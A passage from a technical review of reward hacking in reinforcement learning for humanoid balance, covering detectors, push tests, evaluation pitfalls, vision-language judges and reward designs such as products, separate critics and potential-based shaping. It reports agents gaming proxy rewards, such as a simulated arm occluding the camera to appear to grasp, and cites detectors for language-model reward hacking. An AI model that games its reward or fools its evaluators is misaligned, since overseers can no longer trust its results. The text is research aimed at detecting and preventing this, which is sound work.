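Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, use statistical detectors. One raises an alarm when the ratio of proxy reward to true reward departs from its normal value, and another when the correlation between them drops. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, they report a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%, so about a fifth of the alarms were false and the detectors missed about a fifth of the cases. These figures pool video games, grid worlds and simulated robots, and the team chose the detection thresholds using the same labelled episodes. These two detectors also need a measure of the true objective. For the simulated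 robots this was energy efficiency, which is a poor stand-in for balance. A designer who can measure the true objective could plot it and see much of the problem directly.

Other recent detectors work on language models. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines examples from eleven datasets and reports AUROC scores from 0.817 to 0.962 for language models that read transcripts. The strongest models did less well on long tasks that involve tools. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a harder task, which is to find when reward hacking began during training without seeing the parts of the reward. A robot's designer can usually see those parts, but works with joint angles and forces instead of readable text, so these scores are a poor guide to how well a detector would work on a humanoid.

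In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a simple alarm. Their system briefly trains an agent on a reward written by a language model, then warns the model of possible reward hacking if the average reward is above 0.5 while the success rate is below 20%. The alarm caught a clear case in a puzzle where the agent had to find a key and open a door. The reward included 0.02 points for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles, succeeding about 5% of the time.

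The alarm also caused harm on another puzzle, where removing it raised the average success rate from 71% to 100% in a comparison with only three runs of each version. False warnings had apparently led the language model to rewrite rewards that were working. A separate test suggests that much of the system's benefit came from a fixed list of common reward faults in the prompt. With the list and the raw numbers but no specific warnings, the success rate on this puzzle was 71%, compared with 12% for the numbers alone. The full system reached 87%, but its lead over the 71% version was within the range of chance.

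The alarm failed on two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the running HalfCheetah. Their tasks have no definition of success, so the software recorded a success rate of zero however well the robot moved. The system therefore warned of reward hacking in every round, and the language model removed useful terms from the reward. Wang and colleagues replaced the alarm with a check on whether the return was falling or had levelled off, which stopped the false warnings but did not reliably improve performance. Hopper reached an average return of 472 with the new check, compared with 882 after longer training on the standard reward. A check on the return alone would also miss the robot in the table at the start of this section, whose return was still climbing after it had stopped walking.

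## Testing the behaviour instead of the reward

Designers can't tell from the reward alone whether a robot balances, so they also need to measure balance directly. The simplest test is to time how long the robot stays on its feet. This identifies a robot that falls without being pushed, but one that stands on flat ground for a minute may still fall when nudged. A more demanding test is to push the robot with a known force and direction and record whether it recovers. For walking and one-legged poses, designers should also measure how much weight each foot carries.

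### What counts as a recovery

A short push is best measured by its impulse, the force multiplied by its duration. Dividing the impulse by the robot's mass gives the speed that the push adds to the centre of mass. *RecoverFormer* (2026) tests a simulated Unitree G1, which weighs 35 kilograms, with pushes of up to 300 newtons for 0.1 seconds. The strongest push has an impulse of 30 newton-seconds and adds about 0.86 metres per second. If the centre of mass is 0.7 metres high, the capture point jumps about 23 centimetres, well past the edge of the feet, so the robot has to step.

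The pushes come from eight directions, with 200 episodes for each force. The robot passes if it never tilts more than 45 degrees and is standing stably again within 10 seconds. It recovered from every push of up to 100 newtons and from more than 68% of pushes at 250 to 300 newtons. After a 250-newton push, the torso's tilt peaked at about 20 degrees, so the robot would have kept Isaac Gym's full uprightness bonus throughout.

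Other tests define recovery differently. *P-BFM* (2026), which trains humanoids to follow movements over uneven terrain, checks whether a pushed robot returns to within 30 degrees of its target heading and 0.5 metres per second of its target horizontal velocity before a deadline of 3 or 5 seconds. It warns that the result is not a general rate of recovery from falls. In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery*, the robot braced itself with its hands against pushes of 300 newtons or more before it stood up again. This would pass a test that checks only the final posture but fail one that allows only the feet to touch the ground. Recovery rates are therefore comparable only if the tests use the same rule.

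### A push test on a real humanoid

Most teams have demonstrated balance on hardware with videos, often of a person shoving the robot, but nobody can repeat a shove exactly. *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2023) proposed using a machine to hit the robot instead. Few researchers have access to such a machine, so van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues built a cheaper device for Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, and described it in *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking* (2024).

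Their device connects the robot to a weight by a rope, attached 122 centimetres above the ground. Magnets hold the weight up. When they release it to begin the test, the rope pulls on the robot until a microcontroller disconnects the weight. The force depends on the amount of weight, and the microcontroller controls how long the pull lasts. The team pulled the standing robot forward, backward and to each side, with forces of 79 to 214 newtons for 200 to 500 milliseconds. They planned five trials for each combination but stopped at the first fall to protect the hardware.

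The first policy fell under the longest and strongest backward pull. With sideways pulls, it sometimes withstood a strong pull but fell under a weaker one. Some of these inconsistencies may be due to chance, because a robot with a 20% risk of falling on each trial still gets through five in a row about a third of the time.

Van Marum and colleagues suspected that the training pushes had been too limited. These had reached 800 newtons but lasted only 20 milliseconds, so the strongest had an impulse of 16 newton-seconds, about the same as the weakest pull in the test. The team retrained the policy with the same reward but with pushes of 20 to 200 newtons lasting 200 to 500 milliseconds. The new policy passed every test and also withstood single pulls of 258 newtons. The original policy's total reward would not have revealed its weakness, because the training pushes were too small to expose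 it. However, the new training pushes closely matched the test, so the perfect score is weaker evidence of how the robot would handle a blow at another height or in mid-stride.

The study also shows why foot contact matters. When van Marum and colleagues rewarded only the commanded velocity and orientation, the simulated robot hopped on both feet. It followed its commands, so it would have passed a test of speed and heading. In a separate hardware test, the first policy walked at 1.13 metres per second when commanded to walk at 1, although it had walked slightly too slowly in simulation.

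More recent hardware tests use falling or swinging balls. *Booster Lab* (2026) describes a humanoid that stayed up when hit by a 10-kilogram ball released from a height of 1.3 metres, with an estimated impulse of up to about 50 newton-seconds. A ball of this mass gains about that much momentum in a 1.3-metre drop, so the estimate seems to be based on the ball passing all of its momentum to the robot. In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026), a 500-gram steel ball swings from a fixed height into a standing four-legged robot. The robot's feet start in the same place each time, but its body pose varies a little, so the ball doesn't always strike the same spot.

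The swinging-ball test follows a draft method from ASTM, a standards organisation. ASTM's *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (2023) says the work is needed because no standard exists in this area. The method was still in development in August 2026. *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark*, a proposal from the US standards agency NIST, says nobody has rigorously measured humanoids against one another since the DARPA Robotics Challenge, for which NIST designed tests in 2013 and 2014. The Robot Report's *NIST proposes a baseline performance benchmark for humanoid robots* (2026) dates the proposal to April 2026.

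### An average that hid a 59-degree miss

A test can also report success when the robot has failed. Bora describes four such errors from the project that produced the twisted waist and the impossible one-leg pose.

A robot was learning to lift a leg by following a reference motion. Training used a gate, a rule that decides when to move on to a harder version of a task. The gate enlarged the motion whenever the average joint error was below 0.25 radians (14 degrees). It passed a policy whose lifting hip missed its target by 59 degrees, because the logged average was only 0.06 to 0.07 radians (about 3 to 4 degrees).

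The average covers n joints and T time steps:

ē = (1/nT) Σ |eⱼ(t)|

Suppose one joint misses by e\* for a fraction ρ of the motion, and every other error is at most ε. The large miss adds at most ρTe\* to the sum, and everything else adds at most nTε. Dividing by nT gives

ē ≤ ρe\*/n + ε

A gate with threshold τ therefore accepts every miss smaller than n(τ − ε)/ρ. Bora tracked ten joints, and the miss lasted for about 30% of the motion, so a miss of 59 degrees (1.03 radians) adds only about 0.03 radians to the average. Even if the other errors were as large as 0.05 radians, the gate would accept a miss of up to 6.7 radians. That is more than a full turn, which no hip can miss by, so the gate could not reject any motion in which only the hip failed.

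Requiring the robot not to fall made no difference, since a robot that keeps both feet down is unlikely to fall. The gate enlarged the motion seven times, about as fast as its rules allowed, and never blocked an increase. Bora points out that a gate that always passes gives no information about the robot's skill, and recommends logging how often it blocks an increase. A robot that had mastered the lift would also pass every time, so a gate that never blocks an increase should be checked but isn't necessarily faulty.

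The remedy is to test the peak error, which is the largest error in any joint that the motion is supposed to move. Bora also requires the lifted foot to carry less than 1 newton for a minimum share of the lift and to reach a minimum height. Averaging may also explain an earlier result from *HuB*, in which OmniH2O's position error was nearly as low as that of the successful method, although the robot never lifted its foot under OmniH2O.

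A strict test can also be impossible to pass. At one point Bora required the foot to be in the air for 50% of the lift, but in the half-size reference motion it was in the air for only about 30%. Playing back the reference before training shows what a policy can reasonably achieve, and the threshold should not be higher than that.

### A foot that only noise lifted

During training, PPO adds random noise to the policy's actions so that the robot tries new movements. The training log therefore shows the combined effect of the policy and the noise. In Bora's log, foot height reached 61% to 69% of its target, but without the noise the policy didn't lift the foot at all.

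The noise shifted the ankle's target angle by about 40 degrees and the hip's by about 6. The ankle shift was enough to tip the foot onto its toe, which raised the foot's centre of mass and registered as height. The foot was still carrying about 360 newtons, more than half of the robot's weight.

Collecting more rollouts would only have measured the effect of the noise more precisely, without correcting the error. Testers should switch the noise off and count a foot as lifted only if it carries almost no weight. They should also vary the starting position, because without noise a simulated robot may repeat exactly the same movement in every rollout.

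### Pushing every robot at the same moment

Simulators make it easy to push many robots at once. Bora's test reset them together and, after a fixed time, pushed them all at the same instant by suddenly changing their velocity. A 0.5 m/s push from one side knocked over 88% of the robots, but a 2.0 m/s push from the same side knocked over only 50%.

A walking robot is easier to topple at some points in its stride than at others. The robots had started together, so they were all at nearly the same point when they were pushed, and the test measured the risk of falling at that point rather than the average over the whole stride. Adding more robots would have reduced the random error in the result without correcting this bias.

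Bora corrected the test by pushing each robot at a random time within a one-second window, which is longer than one cycle of steps. The fall rate then rose steadily with the strength of the push:

| Speed of push (m/s) | Standing robots that fell | Robots walking at 0.6 m/s that fell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 3% |
| 1.0 | 38% | 27% |
| 1.5 | 44% | 35% |
| 2.0 | 62% | 47% |

An apparent difference between pushes from the left and the right also disappeared. Judging from the percentages, each figure seems to cover 128 robots, 32 for each of four push directions. If so, the overall trend is clear, but neighbouring figures such as 27% and 35% could differ by chance. Standing robots fell more often than walking ones at every push strength, perhaps because a walking robot is already taking steps.

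A window that lasts a whole number of cycles gives every part of the cycle equal weight. If a cycle takes 0.8 seconds, a one-second window covers a quarter of it twice, so that quarter counts double.

*P-BFM* always starts its pushes 2.0 seconds into the rollout, so the robot is always pushed at the same point in a given movement. Testing many movements and terrains spreads the pushes over different poses, but the test would still miss a weakness that appears only at another point in a movement.

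### Any direction or every direction

The fourth error was in how Bora's code summarised the data, not in the data itself. For each direction d, the code found m(d), the strongest push that the robots could take without a single fall. It then reported the largest m(d), which shows only that the robots survive a push of that strength in *some* direction. To support a claim about *every* direction, it should have reported the smallest. The result looked clean even though 38% of the robots fell when pushed in another direction.

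A tester should therefore report the result for the worst direction. Even the corrected table above combines four directions. While walking, the robots fell in 30% of sideways pushes and 26% of pushes from the front or back. That difference is small, but it could be much larger on another robot. A small test with no falls also leaves the risk uncertain. If 32 robots all survive, the true risk of falling could still be as high as about 9%, at the 95% confidence level.

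Tests should cover other conditions too. One of Bora's policies was trained with the arms fixed, and the robot fell when an arm was held out to the side. A test with the arms at rest would have missed this. Designers should also keep conditions the same when they compare policies. In the same project, the schedule of walking speeds had reached 1.7 metres per second by the end of one training stage but restarted at 1.0 in the next, so the logged scores from the two stages came from tasks of different difficulty.

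### Watching the robot

All four errors come from reducing a movement to a number. Watching the robot avoids some of them. If the camera shows a twisted waist or a foot that never leaves the ground, a person would notice it even if nobody had thought to measure it.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a joint project with DeepMind in which a person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one in each pair that looked closer to the goal. The software fitted a reward function to these choices, and reinforcement learning then trained the robot on that reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip this way from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time.

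In another task, a simulated robot that had to grasp objects learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The person judging the clips approved them, so training reinforced this behaviour. Dharna and colleagues attribute the failure to the single viewpoint, which gave little information about depth. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

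In this case, the judgement was also the reward, so training favoured whatever fooled the viewer. A video made only to test a finished policy doesn't have this effect, but it can still mislead by accident. For example, a humanoid's forward lean is hard to judge from directly in front. A second camera at the side would help, but neither view reliably shows whether a foot touching the floor is carrying weight.

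### Vision-language models as judges

Watching thousands of rollouts takes a long time, so some teams instead use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such models on 2,197 recorded robot-arm attempts from 14 public sources. Each model received the task instruction and the recording and judged whether the robot had succeeded. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identified correctly, so guessing gives 50%.

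The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 77%. The models did well when they could judge the outcome from which object had moved, and much worse when the outcome depended on physical contact. On assembly tasks, which require parts to fit together, none scored above 60%.

One recording closely resembles the grasping illusion. Some grapes appeared from one camera to be in the robot's grip, while two other cameras showed them still on the table. Gemma-4-31B-it received all three views and still classified the attempt as a success. Navasardyan and colleagues found that the model tended to label attempts successful when the evidence was unclear, although they examined only a small share of its errors by hand. Longer reasoning didn't seem to help, since the model's wrong answers involved more reasoning on average than its right ones. Cropping the video to the important area corrected 223 of Gemini's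 errors but introduced 160 new ones, raising its score by 2.3 percentage points.

Specialised training did not help either. All five models trained to detect robot failures scored below the general models they were built on, though two of the differences were tiny. One of the five, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6%. This is another misleading average, because about 80% of the attempts in the test set were failures, so a model could score 80% by always answering "failure". In *FailBench*, RoboFAC-7B labelled 58 of 60 attempts from the same source as failures, though half of them were successes.

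Newer models may be considerably better. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reached a balanced accuracy of 93.3% on 268 attempts by a low-cost arm, using only four frames from each video. Chen's own model, trained partly on recordings of the same kind of arm, scored 95.2%, but the difference could be due to chance. Gemini 3 Flash had scored only 71% on attempts from the same collection in *FailBench*, though the comparison is rough because the two studies selected different attempts.

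Chen's model fell to 78.2% on recordings from laboratories and robots outside its robot-specific training data, slightly below the 79.4% of the model it was built on. Chen also asked a person to label 200 videos that robot owners had shared online, and 65 of them were too ambiguous to label. The model's 93.3% accuracy covers only the other 135, but a judge that must answer yes or no would also have to classify the ambiguous ones.

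Some judges mistake successes for failures more often than the reverse. *OSCAR* (2026) compared GPT-5's labels with human labels on 100 clips of real robots, half of them successes. GPT-5 matched 78 of the human labels, correctly labelling 90% of the failures but only 66% of the successes. With those error rates, a robot that succeeds 80% of the time would appear to succeed about 55% of the time, and one that succeeds 20% of the time would appear to do so about 21% of the time. The judge would still rank the two robots correctly but would understate the difference between them. Designers could correct for this if they measured the judge's error rates on their own robot against a set of human labels.

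Navasardyan and colleagues tested only tabletop robot arms and note that nobody knows whether humanoids pose the same difficulty. Balance depends heavily on contact, where these models were weakest, so a designer has little reason to rely on one to judge whether a lifted foot is off the ground. In a simulator, the designer can check this directly by reading the force on the foot.

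## Designing the reward so that no term can stand in for the rest

When a test shows that a robot kneels or keeps both feet down, the quickest fix is to add a penalty for that behaviour, but the penalty is part of the same weighted sum as the other terms, so enough points from those terms can still outweigh it. Designers can limit this by multiplying the terms, rewarding balance more directly, or having the algorithm estimate the value of different terms separately.

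### Multiplying the terms

Suppose a kneeling robot scores 1 for uprightness, 0.2 for height and 1 for stillness. The average is 0.73, so the robot appears to have almost learned to stand. The product is only 0.2. If every score lies between 0 and 1, the product can't exceed the lowest score, so good posture can't make up for a lack of height.

A product also rewards improvement in the robot's worst score more than an average does. If the kneeling robot raises its height score from 0.2 to 0.3, the average rises by 0.03 and the product by 0.1.

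Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *HumanoidBench*, use a product for a balancing task. A simulated Unitree H1, a full-size humanoid with two dexterous hands added, stands on a board that rests on a ball. The reward at each step is

r = effort × stillness × height × uprightness

The robot can earn at most 1 point a step, or 1,000 points in a full 20-second episode. The episode ends early if the board touches the floor.

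The factors come from a tolerance function, which turns a measurement into a score. The score is 1 while the measurement stays within set bounds and falls as the measurement moves outside them. A margin sets how gradually the score falls.

| Factor | Full score | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the head | 2.15 m or more | 0.41 m |
| Uprightness (cosine of the tilt) | 0.9 or more, a tilt of up to about 26 degrees | 1.9 |
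| Stillness (forward and sideways speed, averaged) | No movement | 2 m/s |
| Effort | No motor command | 10, but the factor never drops below 0.8 |

The margins determine how strict each factor is. Suppose each score falls along a bell curve to 0.1 at the end of its margin, as Huang and colleagues' score for head height does. A robot whose head is 0.41 metres too low then scores 0.1 for height. The uprightness margin extends until the torso is upside down, so a horizontal torso still scores 0.60. This reward therefore excludes bad postures mainly through the height factor.

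When the reward is a product, weighting a factor doesn't change the ranking of behaviours, because doubling one factor doubles the whole reward for every behaviour. A designer who wants a factor to matter less can widen its margin or give it a floor. The effort factor has a floor of 0.8, so even the most wasteful movement loses only 20% of the reward.

The benchmark's walking task shows how much a product can reduce the reward for standing still. It multiplies posture and effort by a speed factor that reaches 1 at 1 metre per second and has a margin of 1 metre per second. On the assumed bell curve, a robot that stands still earns about 10% of the full reward, compared with 83% of a perfect walker's return under the *REvolve* sum. Another task in the benchmark, walking through a forest of thin poles, gives half its points for stable standing and half for speed, so the same robot would earn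 about 55%.

### When one factor is close to zero

If one factor in a product is close to zero, improving the others earns almost nothing. Raising factor fᵢ by a small amount δ changes the product by

δ × (the product of all the other factors)

In an average of n scores, the same improvement always adds δ/n.

HumanoidBench's standing reward gives the full height score from 1.65 metres. With this reward, a robot lying on the floor would earn almost nothing for rolling over, sitting up or straightening its back, so it might never learn to stand. If it sat up and raised its head to 0.9 metres, its height score on the assumed curve would be only 0.0005. HumanoidBench avoids this problem by starting the robot on its feet. Huang and colleagues start their robot on the ground, but they use a much wider height margin and add the terms together.

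The benchmark's high-bar task probably suffers from a near-zero factor. The robot hangs from a bar and has to swing until it is upside down. Its reward multiplies effort, the height of the feet and a score for an inverted torso. The torso starts upright, so the inversion score starts at its lowest. TD-MPC2, an algorithm that plans with a learned model of the simulation, averaged a return of 0.3 out of 1,000, and the other two algorithms averaged about 9. Sferrazza and colleagues report that the robot learned to hold on to the bar, which kept the episode going, but had difficulty with the rotation. They attribute this to planning over too short a period, despite a reward that gives feedback at every step. Multiplying the terms may have made that feedback too weak to help much.

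Sferrazza and colleagues also tested the three algorithms on standing and balancing, with a target return of 800 for each task:

| Algorithm | Standing on the floor | Board on a fixed ball | Board on a moving ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 623 | 20 | 46 |
| TD-MPC2 | 809 | 41 | 48 |
| SAC (soft actor-critic) | 208 | 62 | 43 |

Each figure is an average over three training runs of about 48 hours. Even the best returns from each run averaged no more than 122 on the board.

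The product is unlikely to explain the failures on the board. The robot starts upright, so the product's factors should be high from the first step. The standing task also uses nearly the same product, and TD-MPC2 reached the target there. The unstable board and the large number of motors are more likely causes. The policy controls 61 motors, 42 of them in the hands, and the algorithms learned walking much faster when the team held the hand motors fixed. These results are from 2024, so they don't show what newer algorithms can do.

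### What a product still allows

Multiplying the terms at each step doesn't stop the robot from giving up reward at some steps to earn more at others, because the return is still a sum over time. In HumanoidBench's hurdle task, the reward drops to a tenth while the robot is touching an obstacle, but the steps before the collision still earn their full reward. Sferrazza and colleagues found that the robot ran at the intended speed but never learned to jump. It settled on poses that let it hit the hurdle without falling.

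A factor can also contain a sum. The stillness factor averages the scores for forward and sideways speed. On the assumed bell curve, a robot that moves forward at 2 metres per second scores 0.1 for forward speed and 1 for sideways speed, so the factor is still 0.55. A forward drift of 0.2 metres per second lowers the factor by only about 1%.

Multiplying reward terms also does not correct a term that measures the wrong thing. The walking reward in HumanoidBench is a product, and the scripted controller described earlier still earned it by rocking in place. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues also applies to products, because it concerns how a reward ranks policies, regardless of the formula used to calculate the reward at each step.

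The largest gap in the balancing reward is that none of its four factors measures whether the robot can stop itself from falling. A robot that stands tall, straight and nearly still earns almost the full reward, even if a slight push would knock it over. If training includes no pushes, the robot can earn that reward without learning to recover from them.

### Rewarding the zero moment point

Several teams have added terms for the physical quantities that determine balance. Xie and colleagues trained a Unitree H1-2, a full-size humanoid, to walk without cameras along paths that narrowed to 20 centimetres. One of their terms rewards the robot for keeping the zero moment point near the centre of its support:

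r = exp(−d / 0.05)

Here d is the horizontal distance in metres between the two points. The term is 1 at the centre, 0.37 at 5 centimetres and 0.14 at 10 centimetres. This is the pointed curve described earlier, so even small errors reduce the term. Xie and colleagues simplify the calculation by taking the centre of support to be the average position of the feet touching the ground.

They trained policies with and without this term in one simulator and compared them in another. With the term, the robot travelled farther and succeeded more often in most settings. The evidence is only moderately strong, since they trained three policies of each kind and published the results as curves without exact figures. Oddly, the robot trained without the term did better on the steepest slope than on the two gentler ones, which the team suspects was due to overfitting.

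On the hardest versions of paths 25 to 35 centimetres wide, the robot covered at least 4 metres, the threshold for success, in 89% to 100% of episodes with the full method. When the team fixed the robot's upper body, the same method succeeded in only 0% to 25% of episodes. The robot evidently needed to move its arms and torso to balance, and the reward for the zero moment point could not make up for holding them still.

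The new term is still a proxy, because it depends on where the feet press on the ground, and a robot can press in the right place while it is falling. The hypothetical robot from earlier, whose centre of mass was moving forward at 0.5 metres per second, would earn the full term by pressing at the centre of its support as its body accelerated away. Pressing with its toes would slow the fall, but if they were 10 centimetres from the centre, the term would drop to 0.14. Staying up may be worth that loss over a whole episode, but at that moment the term rewards the wrong response.

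### Rewarding the centre of mass

*HuB* rewards the robot for keeping its centre of mass above its support area, and tests training without this term. The table compares the term's effect with that of other parts of the training, using success rates from 100 simulated episodes of each pose.

| Left out of training | Swallow Balance | High kick |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Centre-of-mass reward | 99% | 98% |
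| Penalty for feet too close together | 96% | 100% |
| Simulated noise in the tilt sensor | 92% | 93% |
| Frequent small pushes | 90% | 89% |
| Penalty for wrong foot contacts | 74% | 62% |

Removing the centre-of-mass reward, which *HuB* describes as critical, barely changed the success rate but made the robot less steady. Without it, the support foot slipped at 91 millimetres per second in Swallow Balance, up from 81, and both feet left the ground for an average of 3.4 frames during the kick, up from 1.3. The reward might matter more in another project, because *HuB* had already discarded the reference motions with the worst-placed centres of mass.

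A robot that should be standing on one leg can also exploit the reward by putting its other foot down, which enlarges the support area and makes it easier to keep the centre of mass above it. Only the contact penalty directly discourages this, which may be why removing it did so much more damage, even with the centre-of-mass reward still in place.

### Rewarding the capture point

*Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* rewards both the centre of mass and the capture point, and penalises sudden changes in the body's momentum. In 10,000 simulated trials from varied starting poses, the robot got to its feet 93.4% of the time, taking 5 seconds on average.

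The failed version described earlier is weak evidence for the balance terms, because it also lacked the training schedule and the balance information used in the value estimate. In the full version, that schedule began with torque limits ten times those of the real motors and gradually lowered them. The extra strength could easily have determined whether the robot discovered how to get up. The paper acknowledges that the three changes were not tested separately, so the contribution of the reward terms is unknown.

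The formula for the capture-point term also contains a possible loophole:

r = exp(−d² / σ²)

Here d is the distance from the capture point to the edge of the area enclosed by the feet, negative inside the area and positive outside. Squaring d removes the sign, so the reward is highest when the capture point is exactly on the edge. If σ were 10 centimetres, a robot with its capture point 10 centimetres inside the edge would earn only 0.37. The paper describes the term as a penalty for capture points outside the area, so the code may differ from the printed formula.

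Setting d to zero everywhere inside the area would remove this fault, but the robot would then earn the same reward just short of the edge, where a light push could make it fall, as anywhere else inside. It could also spread its feet to make the term easier to satisfy. The term doesn't rule out squatting either, so the reward still needs a height term. In this paper, the separate centre-of-mass term counts every contact with the ground as support, so a robot on its hands and knees can satisfy it too.

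These comparisons indicate that the balance terms contributed less than the systems' overall success rates suggest. Balance information may help more as an input than as a reward, judging by how much Zhou and colleagues' one-leg policy depended on that input. The robot can't exploit an input the way it can exploit a reward term, because an input adds nothing to the return.

### Separate critics for groups of terms

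Huang and colleagues kept a weighted sum but changed how the algorithm learns from it. They use PPO, in which a network called the critic estimates the expected return. An action's advantage is its return minus the critic's estimate, and training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely.

With a single critic, the terms with the largest swings can drown out the rest. Huang and colleagues therefore divide their terms into four groups: the task of standing up, the style of the movement, penalties that keep it smooth, and behaviour after the robot has stood up. Each group has its own critic and its own advantage Aᵢ. The algorithm combines them as follows:

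A = Σ wᵢ (Aᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that group's advantages in the current batch. Dividing by σᵢ puts all the groups on the same scale before the weights wᵢ apply.

For example, suppose the task advantages have a standard deviation of 0.5, the smoothness advantages have a standard deviation of 5, and both average zero. An action that helps the robot rise scores +0.5 for the task but −1 for smoothness. With equal weights, the plain sum is −0.5, so training discourages the action. Normalising each score by its standard deviation gives +1 and −0.2, which sum to +0.8, so training encourages it.

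In their experiment, the robot stood up in 94% to nearly 100% of simulated episodes with four critics, depending on the terrain, but never stood up with one critic and the same reward terms. This is strong evidence that the method helped in their set-up, but it doesn't show that a single critic can't work. Normalising the advantages changes the effect of each weight, so weights that suit four critics may be badly wrong for one. A fairer test would tune the weights separately for the single critic.

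Xie and colleagues estimate the value of each reward term separately and add the estimates, much as MacGlashan and colleagues did. Their robot progressed to harder terrain faster than with a single estimate, which suggests that separating the estimates can help even without normalisation.

### Trades that separate critics leave open

Normalisation changes each group's effective weight to wᵢ/σᵢ, but a gain in one group can still offset a loss in another. The effective weights also shift from batch to batch in ways that nobody chose. For instance, before the robot has ever stood up, the rewards for behaviour after standing are all zero, so the advantages in that group consist only of the critic's errors. Unless the code guards against it, normalisation magnifies these errors to the same scale as the task advantages.

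Within each group, the terms are still added together. Head height and torso orientation share a critic, so the seated robot from the earlier calculation would still score well on the pair. Huang and colleagues partly address this by switching some terms on only when the robot's base is high enough, which amounts to multiplying those terms by 0 or 1. If the terms that switch on are mostly penalties, the robot can earn more by staying just below the required height.

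The robot can also pass the success test while its feet keep moving, because the test only requires its base to reach a target height and stay above it until the episode ends. On the slope, the robot passed in about 98% of episodes, yet its feet travelled nearly four times as far after standing up as they did on flat ground. Some of that movement may be necessary on a slope, but the success rate alone wouldn't show whether the robot was standing steadily or constantly shuffling.

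Separate critics did not prevent violent movements either. When Huang and colleagues removed the limit on how far each action could move the joints, the robot still learned to stand up, but by hitting the ground hard and bouncing. On flat ground, their measure of joint movement between steps rose from 2.9 to 9.5. They also trained the policy to respond similarly to similar situations, which made its movements smoother. Without this training, the physical robot shook and stood up in 11 of 20 trials, while the full method succeeded in all 20.

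## Training methods that keep the task reward in charge

When reward terms are multiplied or given separate critics, each term still has value of its own. Other methods use the helper terms to guide learning but try to rank behaviours by the task reward. Potential-based shaping rewards changes in a helper term instead of its level. Constrained training sets a minimum for the task reward or turns the helper terms into limits.

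### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An untrained program almost never reaches the goal, so they added a reward for getting closer. The program rode the bicycle in a loop and collected that reward on every lap. Riding away from the goal carried no penalty, according to *reward shaping* (nicehiro, 2021), a reader's notes on a later paper about the problem.

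Suppose the bicycle earns 1 point for each metre it moves toward the goal and loses nothing for moving away. If it rides a loop from 100 metres away to 80 and back, it earns 20 points per lap. After five laps it has earned as much as it would by riding the 100 metres straight to the goal, and it can keep earning points by riding more laps.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping reward that closes this loophole. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number that is higher in situations s that look more promising. For the bicycle, it could be minus the distance to the goal. When the robot moves from s to s′, it earns its task reward plus

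F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, γ is 1, and the shaping rewards around a loop of n steps add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s₀) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = 0

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. The bicycle still gains 20 points on the way in but now loses 20 on the way out.

With discounting, the potentials in the middle still cancel, and the total after n steps is

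γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

With γ = 0.99, a lap of 100 steps that starts and ends 100 metres from the goal earns about 63 points from the shaping. Each later lap adds less and the total never exceeds 100, so the old loophole does not return. A bicycle that goes straight to the goal earns 100 points from the shaping, plus the task reward for arriving.

If an episode stops at step n, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) is left over. A humanoid whose potential is uprightness would then get a small bonus for ending with its torso vertical, even if it collapsed. Designers can remove this bonus by setting the potential to zero at termination.

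### What the theorem guarantees

Over a whole episode, the shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to the return of every policy that starts in s₀. Since this amount is the same for every policy, those that are best for the task reward alone are still best after shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) states that potential-based shaping always preserves the set of optimal policies. It also preserves the order of all the others, so it meets the strict condition that Skalse and colleagues derived for an unhackable proxy. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of shaping changes the best policy in at least some environments.

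The theorem holds for any potential, even one that is highest when the robot lies on its back, so it doesn't guarantee that a potential will help training succeed. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora showed that, for several algorithms, shaping leads to the same updates as using the potential to set the starting estimates of future reward. The potential therefore works like a first guess, which saves time if it is good. If it is bad, the robot has to unlearn it, and training may stop before that happens.

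Potential-based shaping also doesn't remove a local optimum. It adds the same amount to every policy's return, so if every small change to a policy that stands still lowers the task return, it also lowers the shaped return. Shaping can still help an algorithm that has to estimate differences in return between neighbouring policies from a limited number of rollouts. If the task reward is higher for kneeling, shaping preserves that fault.

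### Potential-based rewards on a running humanoid

Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated MIT Humanoid in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023). They fixed the arms and trained a policy to run at commanded speeds by controlling ten leg joints. The baseline reward had terms for speed and turning, penalties for effort and jerky motion, and a large penalty for termination. They added three helper terms to this baseline, for an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 metres and tidy leg angles. One version rewarded the level of each helper term in the usual way, and another used each term as a potential.

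They trained each version, and the baseline alone, ten times with PPO. Each run simulated 4,096 robots for 1,000 rounds and took about half an hour on a desktop computer. They scored every policy on the baseline reward only, to make the comparison fair.

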